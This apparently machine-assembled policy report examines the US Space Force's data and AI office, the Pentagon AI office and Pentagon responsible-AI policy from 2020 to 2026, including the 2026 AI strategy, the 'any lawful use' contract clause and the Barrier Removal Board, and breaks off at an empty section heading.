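# The US Space Force Chief Data and AI Office, the Pentagon's AI Office and Responsible-AI Policy

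## The Space Force office and the offices above it

The United States Space Force, the youngest of the country's military services, has a small headquarters office for data and artificial intelligence (AI). The head of the office, the Chief Data and AI Officer, writes the service's data and AI strategy and sets the rules under which its units manage and share data. Much of the policy behind those rules comes from two larger organisations. One is the Department of the Air Force, the civilian-led military department that contains both the Air Force and the Space Force. The other is the Pentagon AI office, the central AI organisation of the US Defense Department. Its name was the Chief Digital and AI Office until November 2026 and has been the Super Intelligence Office since. (The Defense Department itself has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.)

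Some of the policy that comes down this chain concerns "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its ethical principles on military AI and the procedures for applying them. Whether it affects a satellite programme depends partly on its wording and partly on the powers of the offices that pass it along, and those powers are narrower than the officials' job titles suggest.

The titles are also easy to confuse. "CDAO" stands for Chief *Data* and AI Officer in the Space Force and the Department of the Air Force, but it stood for Chief *Digital* and AI Officer at the Pentagon AI office. The Pentagon office had a broader job, as the word "Digital" suggests. It also supervised the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Space Force post is mostly about governance.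 The Department of the Air Force's official biography of Chandra Donelson, who held the post until April 2026, described the work as developing and enforcing strategy and policy, overseeing the service's data and widening access to it. The Potomac Officers Club's speaker biography, *Chandra Donelson*, also lists responsible AI among the duties.

The Space Force's intelligence staff has its own chief data and AI officer, Col. Jesse Rosenbaum, who leads policy for intelligence-related AI, according to a speaker biography from AFCEA NOVA, a chapter of a military communications association. The Department of the Air Force, one level up, draws a matching boundary. *Chief Information Officer* (2023), its directive on that officer's duties, excludes the most tightly held intelligence data and any technology funded by intelligence budgets. An AI tool for analysing satellite intelligence can therefore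 fall outside the chain of authority that governs the rest of the service.

### From the field commands to S6

The Space Force's field commands are the large organisations below its headquarters. Space Systems Command buys satellites and ground systems, Space Training and Readiness Command trains people, and Combat Forces Command (formerly Space Operations Command) runs operations. The Space Force data and AI office belongs to S6, the headquarters staff for cyber and data.

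S6 is fairly new in its current form. Lt. Gen. DeAnna Burt, then the service's operations chief, explained in August 2025 that the Space Force had merged its technology and innovation office with the cyber staff from her own portfolio, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force gets new senior leader for cyber and data* (2025). Charleen Laughlin, a civilian executive equal in rank to a three-star general, took charge in June 2025. Her official biography, the U.S. Space Force's *Charleen D. Laughlin*, lists cybersecurity, communications and information technology in her portfolio alongside data and AI, so she has much else to attend to besides AI. She still held the post in April 2026, when Sodders (2026) reported on her keynote speech in *Space Systems Command's 8th Annual Cyber Expo Addresses Cyber Readiness*.

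The U.S. Space Force's *Data & Artificial Intelligence FY 2025 Strategic Action Plan* (2025), a list of tasks with owners and due dates, shows most clearly how S6 and the field commands deal with each other. S6 was to publish a charter for a service-wide data and AI board, set up three working groups and issue a guidebook on who is responsible for data and AI at each stage of their life cycle. Each field command was to charter a governance body and send up quarterly reports of its meetings. Every organisation in the service also had to register all its AI uses in an online system, CLARA, by the end of September 2025.

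CLARA belongs to the Department of the Air Force, whose Chief Information Officer's staff launched it in August 2024. Venice Goodwine, then the Chief Information Officer, said that Congress required an inventory of AI so that the department could report what it spends, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force releases new tool to track development, spending on AI efforts* (2024). An entry by a small Space Force unit can therefore end up in a report to Congress. Goodwine said CLARA was meant to track progress, spending, duplication and the working time that AI saves. Those purposes did not include checking an AI system's risks or its fit with ethical principles, and a full register would not by itself show that anyone had checked either.

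### The Department of the Air Force

The next level up is the department's Chief Data and AI Office, which is part of the Chief Information Officer's organisation. The department set up a data office in 2017 and added AI to its work in 2021, Hansen reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. Susan Davenport led the office in April 2026, when the department released new data and AI strategies, according to the U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. The Chief Information Officer is Ashley Devoto. Edwards (2026) reported her appointment in June in *Ashley Devoto Named Air Force CIO*.

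Under the 2023 directive, this office leads policy, governance and implementation for AI and responsible AI across the Air Force and the Space Force, so it is the Space Force's nearest formal source of responsible-AI policy. It also keeps an inventory of the department's data and represents the department on the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Council, where the military departments meet with the Pentagon AI office.

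In April 2021, the Department of the Air Force issued an instruction that set standards for sharing data. A companion memo ended the need for a support agreement each time two of the department's organisations exchanged data. In June 2024, the department also released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the military's unclassified network, for use by the Air Force and the Space Force.

Under the Department of the Air Force's AI strategy (April 2026), requests for shared tools go up to the Chief Data and AI Office. The office collects these requirements through its governance bodies and works with the officials who run procurement for each service to steer them through budgeting and acquisition.

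In 2024, Donelson became acting chief data and AI officer for the whole department while keeping her Space Force job, as MeriTalk reported that April. The Potomac Officers Club biography dates the arrangement from March to October. For about seven months, she both issued department policy and received it for the Space Force, which must have made alignment easier and independent checking harder.

### Command, budgets and contracts

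A data and AI officer may have the authority to write policy but not to order a commander to follow it, fund it or put it into a contract. Mission Directive 1-1, dated 8 April 2026, sets out who holds the other three powers (Department of the Air Force, 2026).

The chain of command runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the Secretary of the Air Force, and then to military commanders. The heads of the field commands report to the Chief of Space Operations, the general who leads the Space Force, not to S6. Forces assigned to combatant commands, the joint headquarters that conduct operations, fall under a separate chain of command.

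The directive limits S6's authority even on policy. Space Force headquarters staff may develop and recommend policies, but they must do so through the responsible official in the Secretariat (the Secretary of the Air Force's civilian staff), and the Secretary approves them. By law, only the Secretariat performs certain functions, including acquisition, financial management and information management. Staff under the Chief of Space Operations may advise on these functions or take part in them under a Secretariat official's direction, but no Space Force headquarters office may run them.

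The Secretary of the Air Force is responsible for budgets, and submits them and defends them before Congress after hearing recommendations from the service chiefs. The Chief Information Officer reviews requests for information technology and can advise the Secretary to change or end a programme. The department's Chief Data and AI Office has its own money only for tools that serve the whole department.

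The fiscal 2025 plan divided responsibility for the Unified Data Library, the Space Force's shared store of data for tracking objects in space and other missions. S6 and Space Systems Command were to write down what the service needed from the library. Space Systems Command was also to enrol it in a Pentagon scheme for buying software and report on its performance. S6 could not approve turning the prototype into an established acquisition programme. That required the signature of the senior acquisition executive, and the plan gave that task to the Assistant Secretary of the Air Force for Space Acquisition and Integration.

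Perez, also writing for MeriTalk, reported that Donelson was responsible for a portfolio of more than $4 billion. Given where the directive puts budgets and contracts, that figure is more likely the value of programmes she oversaw than money she could spend.

The office's own powers are softer. It chairs meetings, sets standards and decides how exceptions work. The U.S. Space Force's *USSF Data & AI Officer, S6D Job in Pentagon, Arlington, VA* (2026), the advertisement for Donelson's successor, asks for someone to lead governance forums and establish "disciplined waiver processes". A programme manager who needs a waiver to build a separate data system must at least explain why. But the advertisement links those waivers to fragmentation and duplication, and does not mention ethics.

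### The Pentagon AI office

The Pentagon's AI office, at the top of the policy chain, has moved once within the Pentagon, in 2025, and changed its name once, in 2026. Its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, began in 2018 and reported to the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer. On 8 December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered a successor that would report directly to the Deputy Secretary. Hicks later said the change was meant to give the new office more power.

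According to the Congressional Research Service, a memo of 1 February 2022 directed the Pentagon's AI office to lead strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, provide shared digital infrastructure, spread proven tools across the department and break down institutional barriers to adoption. A second memo of the same date distinguished its role from those of other senior officials. Most of what the Space Force receives from the office follows from the duties in the first memo. Policy usually comes through the Department of the Air Force, but software can come more directly. DefenseScoop's *Chandra Donelson departs as Space Force CDAO* reports that Donelson led the Space Force's adoption of GenAI.mil, the office's generative-AI platform. The Space Force is supposed to raise obstacles with the office in turn. Since January 2026, obstacles could also go to the Barrier Removal Board, which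 the Secretary's 2026 AI strategy created and which can waive requirements not set by statute.

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the Pentagon's AI office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. In his memo, Feinberg promised that the office would keep its statutory responsibilities and that the move would bring closer links between research and fielding and clearer long-term funding for shared platforms. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion".

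Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that whatever the intent of the move, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Officials defended the move. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting second-in-command, argued that it no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering tools. He said of AI's standing in the department, "if anything, I think it's made it more prominent", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who took over the office, had argued that the Pentagon's innovation organisations were fragmented, with overlapping duties and unclear authority.

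Mapes was defending his own office's position, but GenAI.mil was already in use, which is evidence that the office could deliver quickly. Shanahan's worry was about rank, so both men could be right. The Secretary of the Air Force reports to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense. Before August 2025, the Pentagon AI office could take a disagreement with the Department of the Air Force straight to an official above both. Now it has to go through an Under Secretary first. This extra step matters little when the office is handing out a popular chatbot, but it matters more when the office wants a service to accept a check that slows a programme down. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, also once reported to the same Under Secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that arrangement had "impeded its influence". Congress then required the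 unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

The Department of War renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Existing programmes and partnerships were to continue, and the change was to reach "component headquarters" over the following weeks, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new term does not change existing AI regulations.

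The office did disclose less about its leaders and structure than before. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its redesigned website named only two leaders, its head, Cameron Stanley, and Mapes, whereas earlier versions had named others. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI-enabled command software, and gave no updated account of the office's structure. An organisation chart from February 2025, issued under the office's old initials, CDAO (2025), had shown a deputy for policy and a unit named "Responsible AI". The new website does not show whether that unit still exists or who leads it.

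### The vacancy in the Space Force office

Donelson announced her departure at the start of April 2026. The best-supported date for her arrival is December 2023, which appears in her Potomac Officers Club biography. Perez dates the end of her Army job to the same month, and DefenseScoop gives only the year. Donelson's farewell post mentions "the past two years", which is imprecise but compatible with that date.

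Sources differ on her title. MeriTalk described her as "space data and artificial intelligence officer" in April 2024, while a month later the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force publishes Data, AI strategic action plan* (2024) put "chief" before the title. She moved to an advisory post on personnel technology and AI within the Department of the Air Force.

On 9 April 2026 a spokesperson told MeriTalk that Lt. Col. Gregory Moran had become acting director of the Data, AI, and Software Directorate, which Donelson had also led. The spokesperson did not describe Moran as acting chief data and AI officer. That post was vacant while the service rewrote its description.

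The rewritten post was advertised the next day as "USSF Data & AI Officer", without the word "chief", and was open to applicants until 17 April. Its grade is equivalent to the upper end of the ordinary civil service pay scale. Davenport and Laughlin both belong to the Senior Executive Service, the tier above, so whoever takes the job will be junior to their main counterpart in the Department of the Air Force. The closing date gives little indication of whether the Space Force has hired anyone, because the advertisement was meant to build a pool of candidates for vacancies as they arose.

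As of early December 2026, no public source names a successor or states whether the advertised title has permanently replaced the old one. The advertised title may not last anyway, because Trump's order on "super intelligence" also covers job titles.

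## The Pentagon's responsible-AI policy from 2020 to 2026

The Pentagon's responsible-AI policy began with five Ethical Principles, which Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted in February 2020. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks turned them into a programme of work in 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 they became part of a wider plan for data and AI. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that gives "responsible AI" a new meaning but does not repeal the earlier documents, so officials now have two meanings to work with.

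### The Ethical Principles

Esper acted on recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, according to JAIC's *A Closer Look*, an explainer from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The principles cover combat and non-combat work alike, so they apply to a payroll tool as well as to one that picks out targets. In plain words, they demand the following:

- Responsible: people must use judgement and care, and they remain answerable for how the military develops, deploys and uses AI.
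- Equitable: the department must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff must understand the technology and how it came to be built, and an auditor must be able to examine its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: every system needs a well-defined use, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life.
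- Governable: engineers must design systems so that the department can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

Some of these demands are easier to check than others. A reviewer of a model that predicts satellite collisions could ask to see its written purpose, its test results and the means of switching it off. Judgement and care are harder to check because the principles require "appropriate levels" of them without setting a threshold. The principles also require developers to try to reduce bias, so a system that still showed some bias could comply if its developers had made a serious effort.

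The principles also name no reviewer and set no deadlines. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center took on coordinating their use, and its working groups sought input from the services and from AI and technology experts across the department.

### The Pathway

On 26 May 2021 Hicks issued a memo that reaffirmed the principles and grouped the work of applying them under six tenets. A Responsible AI Working Council, with members from across the department, then wrote the Pathway, which appeared in June 2022. The Department of Defense says it puts the principles into practice through the tenets, with goals, lines of effort and a first set of tools.

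In the Pathway, governance means oversight that continues after a system enters service. Warfighter trust means operators know a system well enough to judge when to rely on it, which requires training and test results. Under the tenet on the product and acquisition life cycle, programme teams are expected to look for risks at the start of a project and keep managing them. Requirements validation makes AI risk part of the military's formal process for deciding what equipment it needs. The remaining tenets cover work with industry, universities and allies (the "ecosystem") and workforce education.

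The Pathway divides this into 64 lines of effort, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO introduces toolkit for AI ethical compliance* (2023). The Pentagon AI office took the work that needed doing only once across the Pentagon, such as coordination and common tools. The military departments had to apply the policy in their own programmes. For the Department of the Air Force, that meant writing AI risks into the requirements for new systems, managing those risks during acquisition and preparing operators to use the systems. The Pentagon AI office could not do these jobs for the department, because its Secretariat controls acquisition and its services train their own people.

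The best-known product of the Pathway is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon AI office released in November 2023. This online platform takes project teams through a modular assessment and builds on earlier Defense Innovation Unit worksheets. The office's responsible-AI division was to keep improving it. ExecutiveGov describes the toolkit as offering guidance. It can help a team that wants to apply the principles find the right questions, but it does not prevent teams from skipping them.

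### The Adoption Strategy

The Department of Defense released its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* on 2 November 2023, replacing its 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. The 2018 strategy had stressed central infrastructure for building AI, along with international leadership on military ethics and AI safety. By 2023, commercial tools had made it easier for separate parts of the department to manage data and develop AI themselves, and the new strategy left more of that work to those parts.

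It has six goals:

- improve the quality and availability of data;
- deliver useful tools for business and for joint warfighting;
- strengthen governance and remove policy barriers;
- invest in infrastructure that different organisations can run separately but connect;
- build partnerships with industry, universities, other agencies and allies;
- hire, train and keep people with digital skills.

The strategy connects its goals in a pyramid called the AI Hierarchy of Needs. Quality data forms the base because every analytic or AI tool depends on it. The middle layer contains analytics and metrics that help leaders understand their own field. Responsible AI is at the top. The strategy defines it as designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with the Ethical Principles while delivering faster insights and better mission results. Data governance supports the lower layers, and testing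 and evaluation support the top one.

Responsible AI has the most prominent place in the pyramid, but it is also the easiest layer to postpone, because a service with poor data and few staff could reasonably conclude that it should improve the base first. The strategy does not call for such a delay, and its section on risk says that leaders and technologists across the department remain committed to the Pathway and the five principles. But the strategy does let each component (a military department, agency or command) tailor its work to its own assessment of how mature its data is.

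Components had a firm deadline of 60 days to name the office responsible for carrying out the strategy, but they did not have to copy the structure of the Pentagon AI office. They also had to write their own guidance and measures for data quality, using seven attributes kept from the 2020 data strategy: data should be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. The Pentagon AI office was to review progress every year and report to the council that includes the military departments.

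The 2023 strategy already emphasised speed. It favoured outcomes over processes, aimed for deployment in hours or days, and proposed to manage risk through continuous deployment and feedback instead of "flawless forecasting". At the launch, Hicks also promised that people would stay responsible for the use of lethal force and in control of all nuclear decisions, according to *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order* (Demarest, 2023).

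### What existed by the end of 2024

In 2024 the Pentagon gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, a plan for complying with government-wide rules on AI. The plan shows that the department already had a responsible-AI toolkit, tools for testing AI and guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In December the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) added a version of the toolkit for generative AI. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) explains that project leaders could use the toolkit's assessments to apply the guidance to their own systems.

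The budget office replaced the rules behind the compliance plan in April 2025, so the plan is now a historical record. Those rules had also exempted AI in national security systems, which include much of what the military uses to fight and gather intelligence. The plan is good evidence that the tools existed, but little evidence of how often weapons or satellite programmes used them.

### The 2026 AI Strategy

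In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War (2026)). The memo set up seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents for battle management and the GenAI.mil platform. It required the Pentagon AI office to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of their public release. It also gave each service chief, including the head of the Space Force, 30 days to name an AI Integration Lead to work with that office.

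The argument for this policy is that military AI is a race. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not say what kind of alignment he meant. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

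The new meaning of responsible AI comes in one paragraph near the end, under a heading that promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Hegseth sets two conditions for the models that the department uses. They must be free of ideological "tuning" that gets in the way of objectively truthful answers, and free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Three orders follow:

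- The Pentagon AI office was to set benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days, by 9 April, and make them a primary criterion in procurement.
- The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment was to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.
- The Pentagon AI office was to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

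The older Ethical Principles require the Pentagon's people to exercise judgement, test systems and be able to turn them off, while the 2026 paragraph is mainly about the supplier's product and terms. An official could in principle satisfy both by buying a model with no restrictions on lawful use and then testing it thoroughly.

The conflict is sharper where Hegseth's memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". The Adoption Strategy treated testing and evaluation as imperative for responsible AI, and the reliable principle depends on them. Some tests are surely slow or redundant and could be removed without harm, but the memo has no rule for telling redundant tests from necessary ones. It also asks officials to weigh such trade-offs as if the country were at war.

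### The "any lawful use" clause

AI companies commonly attach usage policies to their models, and some of these policies forbid lawful uses. The clause is meant to stop suppliers from imposing such limits on the military. Hegseth gives no separate argument for it, but an obvious one is that Congress, the courts and the chain of command should decide what the armed forces may do, and a software vendor should not have a veto.

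The law firm Holland & Knight advised contractors that the clause could create tension with ordinary commercial safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies. Its *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* suggests that some firms may need to consider separate products for the military. The problem is practical as well as ethical, because a guardrail may be part of how a model behaves, and a company cannot always remove it by changing a contract.

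In February 2026, the Pentagon gave the AI company Anthropic an ultimatum while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was voicing ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic lost its legal challenge to the designation in September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*), and former officials asked the appeals court in October to reconsider (Vincent).

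Critics also worry about what the clause does inside the military. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) objects that the memo never mentions the ethical use of AI. On its reading, the clause means that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general, with no higher standard for autonomy. It adds that Hegseth did not expressly rescind the Pentagon's preference for "meaningful human control", so commanders could interpret the position differently or ignore the preference altogether. (The Pentagon's own phrase, in Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".)

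The complaint about the missing ethics is correct, but the reading of the clause goes further than the text. A contract clause determines what a supplier may forbid, and the department can still forbid its own staff from uses the supplier would allow. The fear of confusion is better founded, because without the supplier's limits the Pentagon has to rely more on its internal rules, and Hegseth ordered a review of those rules without stating which to keep.

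More is public about how the Pentagon is carrying out the condition on ideology. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders templates for buying large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The recipients included the Department of the Air Force, so the guidance also applies to Space Force purchases. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), vendors must supply enough information for buyers to judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, and components may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Tenaglia based the templates on an executive order of July 2025 and a budget office memo, and told the department that compliance with them is mandatory.

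### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth created the Barrier Removal Board in a single sentence of the memo. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up the board, which meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements and escalate blockers for immediate resolution". Statute is the only stated limit, with no exception for weapons, safety testing or ethics. The sentence does not require the board to publish its waivers or consult the office that wrote the rule. The Under Secretary also oversees the Pentagon AI office, and is therefore responsible for both much of the department's AI policy and the board that can waive it.

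The board's power must be somewhat narrower than those words suggest. No Pentagon board can waive treaties or the Constitution, even though they are not statutes. A Secretary also cannot delegate a power that belongs to the President, which is why Tenaglia could treat the White House rules on neutral AI as mandatory. The board can waive rules that the Pentagon made for itself, which include nearly all of the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy.

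Congress ordered the Department of Defense to "develop appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for AI, and the department cites that mandate as part of the origin of its responsible-AI work. The board cannot change that duty, but the quoted passage does not specify what the policies must contain. The five principles are the Pentagon's own response to the mandate and do not appear in that passage.

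A directive is the most formal of the three kinds of Pentagon document discussed here, all of which rank below statute. It is an order that remains in force until the department changes or cancels it. A memo can also be binding, since it carries the authority of the official who signed it, but it is easier to supersede with another memo. A strategy mostly sets goals and assigns work, so it contains less that could be waived.

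| Document | Kind | Treatment in the January 2026 strategy | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to develop ethical and legal AI policies | Statute | Not cited; a memo cannot repeal it | No |
| AI strategy (2018) and data strategy (2020) | Strategy | Not cited; the Adoption Strategy had already superseded both | No longer relevant |
| Ethical Principles (2020) | Secretary's memo | Not cited, not rescinded | Yes |
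| Responsible-AI memo (2021) | Deputy Secretary's memo | Not cited, not rescinded | Yes |
| The Pathway (2022) | Strategy with assigned tasks | Not cited, not rescinded | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Directive | Not cited, not rescinded | Yes, on the memo's wording |
| Adoption Strategy (2023) | Strategy | Not cited, not expressly superseded | Yes, where it sets requirements |
| Generative-AI guidance | Memo | Not cited, not rescinded | Yes |

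In his memo, Hegseth ordered components to comply with the "DoD Data Decrees" and cited "Creating Data Advantage", a data-sharing memo that Hicks issued in May 2021, the same month as her memo on responsible AI. He told the Pentagon AI office to enforce the data rules and gave the military departments 30 days to deliver their data catalogues. He gave no similar order to enforce the responsible-AI memo. It remained formally in effect in January 2026, subject to the order to align existing guidance, but with no new deadline for carrying it out.

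## How far the Space Force's plans apply responsible-AI policy

The Pentagon leaves much of the work on responsible AI to the military departments, so its policy affects a satellite programme only if someone lower down has the job of applying it. The best public sources on who has which jobs are the Space Force's action plans for fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 and the Department of the Air Force's AI strategy of April 2026, which covers both the Air Force and the Space Force.

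### The fiscal 2024 plan

The U.S. Space Force announced its first data and AI action plan on 14 May 2024. The plan had four lines of effort: mature governance across the service, a culture that uses data and AI, better technology, and stronger partnerships with government, universities, industry and other countries. All four were meant to produce data with the seven attributes listed in the Adoption Strategy.

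Donelson, who then led the office, said the Space Force needed a coordinated framework to align with the Department of the Air Force. The department lists the plan on its Chief Information Officer's website, along with the Pathway and the Adoption Strategy, and calls it "directly aligned" with its own and the Pentagon's data priorities. That claim does not cover responsible AI. The announcement of the plan does not mention ethics, but it gives only the plan's headings, and the full text is much harder to find. The individual tasks may address ethics, so the omission proves little.

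### The fiscal 2025 plan, task by task

The second plan came out on 19 March 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force publishes 2025 Data, AI strategic action plan* (2025). The fiscal year had begun in October, so the first-quarter due dates had already passed, including the one for the governance charter, and S6 had probably been working from a draft. The third line of effort had changed from "reoptimize" to "rapidly adopt".

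The U.S. Space Force's *Data & Artificial Intelligence FY 2025 Strategic Action Plan* (2025) contains 34 numbered tasks. The table shows the tasks closest to responsible AI, each matched by subject to a tenet of the Pathway or a goal of the Adoption Strategy because the Space Force did not link them itself.

| Task | Owner | Due by the end of | Closest Pentagon policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Publish a charter for the data and AI board | S6 | December 2024 | Pathway: governance |
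| 1.1.2 Appoint data and AI officers in the field commands | Probably all organisations | March 2025 | Pathway: governance |
| 1.2.1 Publish a memo and guidebook on roles | S6 | June 2025 | Pathway: governance; product and acquisition life cycle |
| 1.3.2 Register all AI uses in CLARA | All organisations | September 2025 | Adoption Strategy: governance |
| 2.2.2 Add data and AI literacy to at least two military education courses | Space Training and Readiness Command | September 2025 | Pathway: workforce |
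| 2.2.4 Write a playbook for developing AI skills | S6 and the personnel staff | September 2025 | Pathway: workforce |
| 3.2.2 Identify a benchmark for language models in space operations | Space Systems Command | September 2025 | Pathway: warfighter trust |
| 4.2.1 Hold a symposium on AI in space | S6 and Space Systems Command | March 2025 | Pathway: ecosystem |

Neither the Ethical Principles nor the Pathway appears in the plan. Ethics comes up once, in task 4.2.1, as one of the topics for a symposium with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. The words "risk", "bias" and "safety" do not appear.

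The plans overlap most with the Pathway on governance. The charter and the new officers would give the Space Force people and meetings that could address responsible AI if it were on the agenda. S6's three working groups were to cover data and AI stewardship, AI innovation and adoption, and data standards for testing and training. The stewardship group could take up ethics, but the plan does not assign it that task.

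The roles guidebook (1.2.1) comes closest to the "responsible" principle, since accountability is one of its stated aims. It started from a Pentagon framework that classifies cyber jobs, so it could name who maintains a model without naming anyone who decides whether the model is fit to use.

The literacy tasks leave a similar gap. The plan calls for AI literacy so that Guardians (members of the Space Force) can use AI tools on operational problems. Either a course on writing good prompts or one on recognising when a model is wrong would satisfy task 2.2.2, but the Pathway's idea of trust depends much more on the second.

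Task 3.2.2 bears most directly on whether an AI system works. It required Space Systems Command to identify a standard benchmark for how well large language models perform in space operations, focusing on mission-critical tasks. Such a benchmark would be useful because a model can answer factual questions about satellites correctly and still get the orbital mechanics wrong, or calculate an orbit correctly and give a wrong answer about what another satellite's operator intends. But the task ends once the command has identified a benchmark. There is no pass mark, and no unit has to run the test before it uses a model.

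None of the 34 tasks corresponds to the Pathway's tenet on requirements for new systems. The closest is the statement of needs for the Unified Data Library (3.1.2), which concerns data.

### What became of the tasks

There is little public evidence that the planned tasks have been completed. Space Systems Command has a data and AI officer, Bartley Stewart, so at least one field command has the post that task 1.1.2 called for. Stewart has outlined a scheme that divides the service's AI into enterprise, functional and mission-specific tools. Judging by their names, the categories reflect how specialised the tools are, not how much harm they could do.

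In June 2025 the service also opened registration for its second AI Challenge, a contest for Guardians and others. The U.S. Space Force's *USSF opens registration for second annual AI challenge* links the contest to tasks in the plan, most obviously task 2.3.2, which called for an innovation challenge. There is no comparable public sign of the roles guidebook or the benchmark.

Outsiders cannot check the CLARA entries either. MeriTalk reported that the system requires a common access card, the military's identity card. Outsiders also cannot use the government-wide inventory of AI uses instead, because Congress exempted the Pentagon from reporting to it, according to the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024). In that statement, the Pentagon AI office promised to identify uses that might affect people's rights or safety and make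 sure each followed the required risk practices. The promise was based on White House rules that the budget office replaced in April 2025.

Task 1.2.3 required a fiscal 2026 plan by the end of September 2025, but no such plan appears to be public. In July 2026, the U.S. Space Force's list of data news included the announcement of the 2025 plan and the department's April 2026 strategies, but no Space Force plan between them.

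The Space Force may have kept its plan internal, or a plan from its parent department, the Department of the Air Force, may have replaced it. In February 2025 the department aimed to publish department-wide action plans for fiscal 2026 and 2027 and to have a single tracking system for AI approvals (Department of the Air Force, 2025). It also wanted a dashboard to meet all regulatory reporting requirements on responsible AI, so at that point it still treated responsible AI as something it had to report on.

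### The department's AI strategy of April 2026

The Department of the Air Force cleared its AI strategy for publication on 17 April 2026. The strategy cites four documents as its guides: the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, the 2026 National Defense Strategy, the Adoption Strategy and the 2026 AI Strategy. It leaves out the Ethical Principles, the Pathway and Directive 3000.09.

Including the Adoption Strategy is important because that document defines responsible AI by reference to the Ethical Principles. A reader who followed the citation could conclude that the principles still apply, but one who read only the department's strategy would not learn that they exist. The U.S. Space Force's announcement makes the principles even harder to find, since it mentions only the two documents from 2026.

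In place of the Pentagon's five principles, the department has three of its own, which every AI initiative must follow:

- Meeting the Mission: the department will favour vendors that allow any lawful use of their models.
- Mission-Driven Agility: teams should build prototypes quickly, improve them in steps and design them to work across the services and with allies.
- Foundational Readiness: data must be of high quality and well governed, and systems must be secure, with fallbacks that keep a mission going.

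Some of the content of the Ethical Principles still appears, though the principles are not named. The fallbacks overlap with the "reliable" principle, but they are not the off switch that the "governable" principle requires. The department also wants its AI workforce to be aware of the risks of unintended bias, and its testers must still assess safety.

The sharpest break with earlier policy is the department's plan to move its Data and AI Board "from a posture of risk management to a mandate of aggressive barrier removal". Below the board, a Data and AI Center for Excellence will look for bureaucratic friction and try to eliminate it. Problems the centre cannot solve go to the board and a related group, then, if necessary, to the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. In its February 2025 objectives, the department had planned for a centre with almost the same name to advise on good practice,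 including the responsible use of AI.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a board whose job is to manage risk tends to be too cautious, because it gets blamed when a system fails but seldom when a useful one arrives two years late. The department could have told the board to weigh the harm from both failure and delay, but instead gave it the opposite bias. The department's chief information security officer still handles cybersecurity, but the strategy does not give anyone else the board's wider job of managing risk.

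Testers must produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision" and avoid an exhaustive checklist that would delay it. Testing is to continue after a system enters service, with more scrutiny for riskier missions. This suits AI in some ways, because suppliers update their models often and a long test of last year's version may reveal little about this year's. The weakness is that the strategy sets no minimum for "sufficient" evidence and leaves the details of who decides what to later guidance.

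The department also promises to challenge any older requirement that has no basis in statute and adds no "direct value to the warfighter". Its examples of legal duties it will keep include laws on privacy, information security, records and access for disabled people. The list is not exhaustive, but none of the examples is about the ethics of military AI. A test that exists only because of the Ethical Principles would therefore have to add direct value to the warfighter to avoid being challenged.

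### An illustration: an assistant for satellite operators

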